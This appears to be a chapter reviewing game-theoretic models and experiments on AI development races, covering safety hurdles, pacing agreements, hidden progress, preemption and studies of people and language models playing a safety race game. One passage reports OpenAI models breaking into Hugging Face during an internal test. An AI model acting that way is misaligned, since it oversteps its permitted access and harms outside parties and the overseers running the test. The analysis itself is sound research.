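*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), by one of the same economists, reaches the opposite result. In its model, players choose how tightly to restrict a technology they already have, and looser restrictions make it more powerful in competition. If anyone's version passes an unknown danger point, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the overall risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A player that is more careful than that gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), all the players choose the same restrictions, and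 the player that values winning most determines how loose they can become.

In Polborn's model, recklessness is worst with two players if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. If the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, the motive to loosen restrictions is about a third weaker with five players than with two, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. In the budget model, each firm wins less often when there is an extra rival, and so has less to protect. Whether an extra rival makes a race more dangerous therefore depends on which of these incentives it changes.

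### The price of one month's delay

Gan asks how large a safety benefit a company needs before it will accept one more month of delay, and calls this the hurdle. The main scenario has three equal companies, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If they race at full speed, they take 18 months to get from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

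If the companies survive, one of them wins a commercial prize worth three times what each company keeps whether or not it wins. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning, which are given by a logit contest function with κ = 0.075 a month.

A month's delay reduces a racing company's expected payoff by 2.75%, and the hurdle builds on this figure. The prize accounts for 2.5 percentage points of this loss, because a month's lead or lag changes the company's one-in-three chance of winning it by about 1.7 percentage points. The other 0.25 points come from waiting a month longer for the money.

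In return, the delay makes the company's own work safer. But its work creates only a third of the total danger, so delaying alone removes a third of the risk that all three would remove by delaying together. The company accepts the delay only if a month's wait by everyone would reduce the total risk by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In general,

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain (one half in the main scenario).

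These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks at each moment. At the scenario's level of danger, an 8.3% fall in this hazard lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. A racing company would refuse to wait a month if a month's delay by everyone reduced the risk by less than this.

If a common rule slowed all the companies equally, only the 0.25% loss from waiting would remain, so the hurdle would be 33 times lower. The table shows the difference in results. The research share is the fraction of computing power that each company devotes to improving capability.

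| Situation | Research share | Months to completion | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies racing, with κ half as large | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three companies racing, with κ twice as large | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies, prize unaffected by arrival dates | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
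| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

With two companies, the hurdle is 5.0%. If A and B were those companies and A arrived two months late, A would still have about a 46% chance of winning the prize. Arrival dates in the model aren't random, so A would certainly arrive second, and the 46% is its chance of winning despite that.

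That 46% depends on κ, which Gan fitted to an assumed research share of 50%. An assumed share of 25% would give a κ of 0.061. Because Gan chose the share before fitting κ, the model can't be evidence that competition makes companies devote half their computing power to research.

The 69-month result also makes the odd assumption that companies spend almost nothing on capability research while their stock of chips doubles every six months for nearly six years, growing about 2,900-fold. By the end, 0.06% of that stock provides more computing power than all the chips the companies had at the start. Investors would probably stop paying for so many chips if the technology improved so slowly. The version with a 12-month limit on the delay is easier to imagine, and it still reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

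The contrast is smaller if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, and the hurdle for a racing company falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. Competition for the prize also explains less of the difference. If the risk from full-speed development were below about 12%, companies would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a prize for arriving early.

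### Restraint by one company and by all of them

One company acting carefully alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% research share alone, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring. A milder cut to 10% lowers the chance to 68%, versus 52% if all three made it. The rivals slow down a little in both cases, but they still create most of the danger.

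Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to have internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

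In the model, the accord would not slow the race because each company would gain as much as before from being early. It could still reduce the danger by making the companies devote more of their computing power to safety. If all three raised that share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. They would also race harder, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

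This is a fair criticism of the accord as a way to slow development, although the accord contains no commitment to do that. The model is less informative about the audits themselves, because it doesn't include an auditor who finds a serious fault and persuades a board to hold back an AI model, or a company that postpones a training run because it expects to fail its audit. If such cases were common, the accord would slow companies down even though it doesn't mention speed.

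Gan finds that the race would also disappear if every company published all its capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead, so they would all slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Bostrom's warning that openness could make competition tighter is consistent with this result because it concerns partial sharing, which brings rivals closer together but still leaves a prize for whoever makes the last private improvement. Real companies would almost certainly share only in part, and Gan acknowledges that delays and private research would bring some of the race back.

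### Luck, rivals and the size of the prize

In the models that vary luck, more luck gives developers less reason to give up safety for a small advantage, because that advantage does less to decide the winner. In Gan's model, halving κ cuts the research share from 50% to 8%. Polborn finds that when the contest is decisive enough, players drop all restrictions even if they value winning far less than avoiding catastrophe.

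Luck can also reduce safety. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a less capable developer can win, and such a developer often has the less safe system. In most of the draft's simulations, this loss is smaller than the gain in safety from weaker incentives.

The protection is also limited, because a greater desire to win can cancel it. For two equally capable developers in Emery-Xu's model, safety depends on m × e, so halving decisiveness has no effect if enmity doubles. Gan's hurdle depends on κ × π, so halving κ would change nothing if the prize doubled from half of what the companies stood to gain to all of it.

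The careful-or-fast choice at the start of this section behaves the same way. At σ = 0.5, two developers that valued each other's safe wins at half their own (v = 0.5) both chose to be careful. If they place no value on a rival's safe win (v = 0), each again does better by being fast, getting 0.423 rather than 0.420 when the rival is careful and 0.400 rather than 0.396 when it is fast. Adding rivals can have the same effect. With v = 0.5 and five equal developers, each does better by being fast whether the other four are all careful or all fast. All five then get 0.480, but would get 0.504 if all were careful.

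## Models and experiments in which developers respond to each other over time

A developer that chooses its safety effort once can't react if its rival cuts corners or slows down. Real developers see each other's releases and can adjust their plans many times before the race ends.

### Safe and unsafe steps in a repeated race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides a race into rounds. In each round, a developer takes either a safe step or an unsafe one, which is s times as fast. Developers also earn income during the race, as AI companies do from the systems they have already built. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) sets out the payoffs most clearly. The two developers share 4 units of income each round in proportion to their speed, and a safe step costs 1 unit. At s = 1.5, a developer earns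 the following per round.

| | Rival's step is safe | Rival's step is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe step** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe step** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The developer that completes the required number of steps first also wins a large prize, and the two split it if they finish together. However, a developer that takes only unsafe steps has a probability q of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If half its steps are unsafe, the probability is q/2.

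Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Strategies with higher earnings therefore tend to spread.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe rival and an unsafe one. If it plays safe, it ties with safe rivals and loses to unsafe ones, so it gets a quarter of the prize on average. If it plays unsafe, it beats safe rivals and ties with unsafe ones, which gives it three-quarters of the prize unless it suffers a setback. It also finishes s times as fast, and the model measures earnings per round. Safe play therefore spreads if 1/4 is greater than 3/4 × s × (1 − q), or

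q > 1 − 1/(3s)

At s = 1.5, unsafe play spreads unless the risk of a setback, q, exceeds 78%. Yet developers would earn more by all being safe once q is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%. Between 33% and 78% they face a dilemma, because unsafe play spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off.

When the risk is below 33%, unsafe play is better for all the developers, but only because the model counts earnings per round. If the prize were worth the same whenever it arrived, two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones at any level of risk.

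With a 5% speed penalty, s is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and safe play spreads only if q is above 68%. The threshold remains high because progress in this model involves no luck, so even a slightly faster developer always wins. If the model included as much luck as the running example (σ = 0.2), a safe developer would win 42.8% of races against an unsafe one, and the threshold would fall below 20%.

In a long race, income matters more than the prize because the prize is so distant. Two safe developers earn 1 unit each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 × (1 − q), so both do better if both are safe when q is above 50%. Developers that are always safe spread only if q is above 64%.

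Retaliation closes this gap in a long race. A developer can start with a safe step and then copy its rival's previous move. It is at a disadvantage against an unsafe rival only in the first round, which hardly matters over many rounds, and it gets the full benefit of mutual safety when its rival uses the same strategy. The strategy spreads whenever q is above 50%, which is exactly when safety is better for both developers. It doesn't help in a short race, because an unsafe developer gains half a step in the first round, keeps that lead to the end and wins the prize.

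These long-race figures assume that unsafe steps are never discovered. If customers or regulators discover half of them and the developer earns nothing in those rounds, safe play spreads even when q is zero, although developers would earn more by taking risks whenever q is below 33%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in some conditions but does harm in others by discouraging risks that would leave developers better off. Their measure of welfare includes only developers' earnings, though, and people outside the race might want much more caution.

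It is also unclear how well imitation in a large population describes frontier AI, where a handful of companies may run the decisive race only once. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that unsafe play is less common when a few developers have many more competitors than the rest, but this inequality cannot arise in a two-developer race, where each developer has one competitor.

### The game played by people

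In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person ran an imaginary company and competed against one other person. A safe step moved the company forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. Players earned the amounts in the table above. From round five on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

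Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. The winner could then lose everything they had earned in the race to a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. Players who tied split the prize and each faced a risk based on their own steps, while a player who lost faced none.

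In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe get an average of 61 points if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. But a single unsafe step beats a rival who is always safe, and it adds little risk. Even at a maximum of 90%, it raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99. As in a race without luck, a small difference in safety can therefore sharply change a player's chance of winning, which may be why people took so many risks.

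Participants chose unsafe steps 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that participants would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk would affect how often they took unsafe steps. Neither prediction held, and the 60% and 90% groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations.

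The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10% later. It differed from the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, which was barely statistically significant. South Africans made up 69% of this group, against 23% and 43% of the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90%. The differences are no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. So the experiment provides only weak evidence that a higher risk of a setback makes people more careful.

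A rival's last step was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose an unsafe step were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just taken one, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The analysis the researchers planned in advance allows for lasting differences between pairs. In that analysis, among players whose own last step was safe, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe step, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs that settled early into safe or unsafe habits.

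The finding in the paper's title, that people who fell behind took more risks, is weaker still. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing an unsafe step by about a quarter, so players who were behind were more likely to choose one. This effect was significant only when the analysis also included each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe step, leaders were instead estimated to be more likely to take another. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they acknowledge that the patterns do not establish what caused people's choices.

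### The game played by language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with language models, keeping the same steps, payoffs and stopping rule. They compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with 340 records from people. The table shows how often each took an unsafe step in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|
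| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People varied much more than any one model. The researchers sorted the records into 11 common patterns of play, and people showed all 11. Every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns, both of which began with both sides playing safe. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half its records fitted none of the common patterns. The models' uniformity may be partly because a model that plays against a copy of itself rarely meets a very different opponent.

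The best predictor of the next choice also differed between models. It was the rival's last step for Claude Sonnet 5, as it was for people, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took unsafe steps 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the researchers told it to act as an executive who liked risk, it took them 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

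A model may also play without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each step, its share of unsafe steps rose from 52% to 61%. The seven models in the main comparison may be more capable, but these results are a good reason not to treat their choices as considered decisions about safety.

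### How far the games apply to companies

People often respond to a rival's risk-taking with risks of their own, which is probably the most useful result for companies. Fernández Domingos and Han note that people behave similarly in experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the tendency does not depend on this one game. But there is little reason to expect the percentages to be the same for companies.

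In the experiment, safe steps were a third slower than unsafe ones, whereas much of the safety work of 2026 probably slowed developers by less than 10%. Players always knew exactly how far ahead their rival was and whether its last step had been safe, while companies usually see only their rivals' finished products. Companies also have much more at stake than the £2 that players could lose, and their boards, investors and safety staff may disagree about what to do.

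The rule that only the winner can suffer a setback is especially unrealistic. It lets a player who is behind take risks that can hurt them only if they win, which encourages the behaviour the paper reports. In reality, a company in second place can also cause an accident, which can harm its rival as well as itself.

### Firms that can speed up or wait

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. In a July statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

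*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines whether two firms that care only about profit would slow AI development without government intervention. In their model, each firm can work at any speed from zero to full speed and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed, whatever the firms do. While either firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. The race has no finish line, so a lead is worth more the larger it is and the longer it lasts.

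Suppose that safety advances at half of full speed, and that a firm working at full speed increases its own profits by 20% a year and reduces its rival's by 10% a year. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far capability has moved ahead of safety. The firms' behaviour then depends on the size of that risk.

| Yearly risk while capability is ahead of safety | What can last when each firm acts in its own interest |
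|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing |

Both limits follow from comparing growth with risk. If the two firms race together, their profits grow by 20% − 10% = 10% a year. If they both keep pace with safety, their profits grow by half as much, or 5%, but without risk. They therefore prefer pacing only if racing carries a yearly risk of more than 5%.

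The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival races whatever the firm does. By slowing to half speed, the firm gives up 10% a year of growth in its own profits, and its rival's progress does just as much damage as before. Slowing is therefore worthwhile only if it avoids a yearly risk of more than 10%. If α is the growth in a firm's profits from its own full-speed work and β is the damage from its rival's, the lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper limit is (1 − g)α.

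The danger depends on the most capable system, so a firm can avoid this risk on its own only if it is ahead. A leader can keep the world safe by moving no faster than safety research, and its follower can work at full speed in the meantime without adding any danger. If A and B are level and A slows down while B races, B's system soon becomes the more capable one and the danger remains.

A leader may therefore wait for its follower. It gives up its lead, but avoids disaster if both firms then keep pace with safety. The follower has a reason to hurry because the sooner it catches up, the less the leader loses by waiting.

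Waiting benefits the leader much less if the follower will keep racing after it catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of a leader that starts level with safety, waiting for such a follower gives the leader a payoff about 1.5% lower than racing immediately. The same leader would wait if it expected both firms to pace afterwards. Between the two limits, the outcome therefore depends on what each firm expects of the other, even though both would get higher payoffs from pacing. Even a leader willing to wait will keep racing if it is so far ahead of safety that safety would take too long to catch up.

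Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by keeping to a safe speed. In the example, if safety advanced at 90% of full speed, the limits would fall to 1% and 2% a year.

A risk the firms accept could still be appalling for everyone else. In the example, they race despite a 4% chance of disaster each year because they count only their lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

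### Hidden progress

Between the two limits, the threat of retaliation can keep both firms at a safe speed. Each firm stays at that speed as long as its rival does, and races forever if the rival exceeds it. The threat is weaker if a firm can race in secret.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms that see each other's systems only at deployment, after a fixed delay. Suppose the delay is a year and a firm that works safely advances at half of full speed. A firm that secretly races then gains a lead of six months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. The rival can start racing too, but it will never close that gap.

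The higher the risk, the longer the delay in seeing each other's work that pacing can survive. In the same example, where firms discount future profits at 20% a year, the formulas give a maximum delay of about 8 months if the yearly risk is 5.5%, and about 17 months if it is 6%. Below 5%, pacing doesn't last even if firms see each other's work almost at once. Above 10%, the danger alone discourages racing, so pacing can survive any delay.

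Outside evaluators working inside the companies could report on unreleased systems, which would shorten the delay before a rival finds out that a company has broken away. A company that expects its rival to find out quickly gains less from breaking away, so this is a good argument for such evaluators even if they have no power to stop a company.

The model assumes that an unreleased system earns nothing and can harm nobody. But unreleased systems can cause damage, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026. A firm racing in secret might therefore create danger sooner as well as gain a lead.

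### When a shared catastrophe does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, December 2025) presents a model with a much bleaker result. In the model, two countries can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes nearly the whole prize. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe.

Say a safe system is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each side 500, and the system is 80% likely to be safe. If A deploys first, its expected payoff is

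0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30

If B deploys first, A's expected payoff is −0.2 × 500 = −100. A therefore prefers to deploy, even though both would be better off if neither did.

The expected loss from catastrophe, 100, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when A compares them. A wants to be first whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deploying is better for A than having no AGI only if the prize is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe cost 1,000 instead of 500, the region would run from 12.5 to 262.5.

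The result depends on the assumption that B will deploy if A does not, and that B's system will be just as dangerous. Suppose instead that B deploys with probability x if A waits, and that otherwise nobody deploys. A's average loss from waiting is then 100x, so A does better to wait if x is below 30%. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, that threshold rises to 65%, so a worse catastrophe does make A more willing to wait.

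Fudenberg and Koh also assume that disaster harms both sides equally, but in their model a leader that slows down makes disaster less likely, so the loss doesn't cancel out. Their firms can pause and resume at any time, and a small lead brings only a small advantage. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the game and the loser gets almost nothing.

Tan contrasts this result with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from an unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since their players choose before the race begins and Tan's are already racing. But timing alone doesn't determine whether restraint can last, because even just before deployment, A's best choice depends on what B would do if A waited. Tan's assumption is reasonable if B is about to deploy and cannot see what A is doing, but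 much less so if the two can observe each other and B would also prefer to wait.

In Tan's model, the problem gets worse when a developer believes it is more careful than its rival. If A thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe but B's only 70%, A's expected loss from letting B go first is 150 instead of 100. A would then deploy first even if the prize were worthless.

Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment or having the winner share the prize. Sharing alone would have to be very generous to work. In the example, it would close the suicide region only if the loser received almost 48% of the prize.

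### Laggards that cut corners

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can wait safely because a less capable follower adds no danger. But such a follower may add danger if it can deploy a badly tested system before it catches up.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) studies this possibility in a race between two states. Each state's technical knowledge grows partly by chance. At any point, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

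A laggard's behaviour depends on how far behind it is and how much it would hate to lose. If it is so far behind that even a reckless system would probably fail, it has little reason to build one. If it is close enough to have a chance and regards its rival's victory as a catastrophe, it may cut corners. The leader may then take more risks too, partly to win before the laggard deploys something dangerous. In this case, the world becomes safer if the laggard catches up. If the laggard is only moderately hostile, it does not cut corners, and the danger is greater when the two are level.

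The experiment with people can't test this properly because it did not vary hostility and spared losers any setback. But the draft helps explain why the experiment's results on falling behind might be mixed, since a player's position may have different effects in different situations.

A lead alone therefore does not make waiting safe for A. A moderately hostile B that is four months behind might use the pause to catch up, while a very hostile B might deploy an unsafe system early. A's leaders would need to know how B views losing as well as how capable it is.

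### How a rival's response changes the cost of a small penalty

A 5% slowdown at σ = 0.2 gives A a 42.8% chance of winning if B doesn't react. The table shows how B's response changes this.

| B's response | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Speeds up by 5% | 36.2% |
| Speeds up by 2.5% | 39.4% |
| None | 42.8% |
| Slows down by 2.5% | 46.3% |
| Slows down by 5% | 50% |

If k is the fraction of A's slowdown that B matches, the small-penalty rule becomes

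loss in win probability ≈ 0.28 × δ × (1 − k) / σ

When B matches the whole slowdown, k is 1 and A loses nothing. When B speeds up by as much as A slows down, k is −1 and A's loss doubles.

Nobody has measured k for AI developers. In the experiment with people, a rival's safe step was associated with a fall of very roughly 7 to 20 percentage points in a player's chance of choosing an unsafe step. If B slowed down by 7 to 20% as much as A, A's chance of winning would rise from 42.8% to only about 43–44%. B might respond more strongly under a clear agreement, but a hostile rival might not slow down at all.

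Hidden progress is less of a problem for small slowdowns than for pauses. Suppose A and B agree to work 5% more slowly, but B secretly continues at full speed. If A finds out after six months and returns to full speed, it has lost about nine days of work, and its chance of winning falls from 50% to about 48%. If they had agreed to stop completely and A found out after six months that B had never stopped, A's chance would be about 19%.

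A small breach is harder to detect, though. At σ = 0.2, an honest B would be more than 5% faster than typical in about 40% of races through luck alone. If A treated every sign of fast progress as cheating and sped up in response, it would often punish an honest rival and restart the race. Pacing by a few per cent therefore probably requires developers to check each other's computing power, staff and safety procedures, because they can't judge each other's effort well enough from results.
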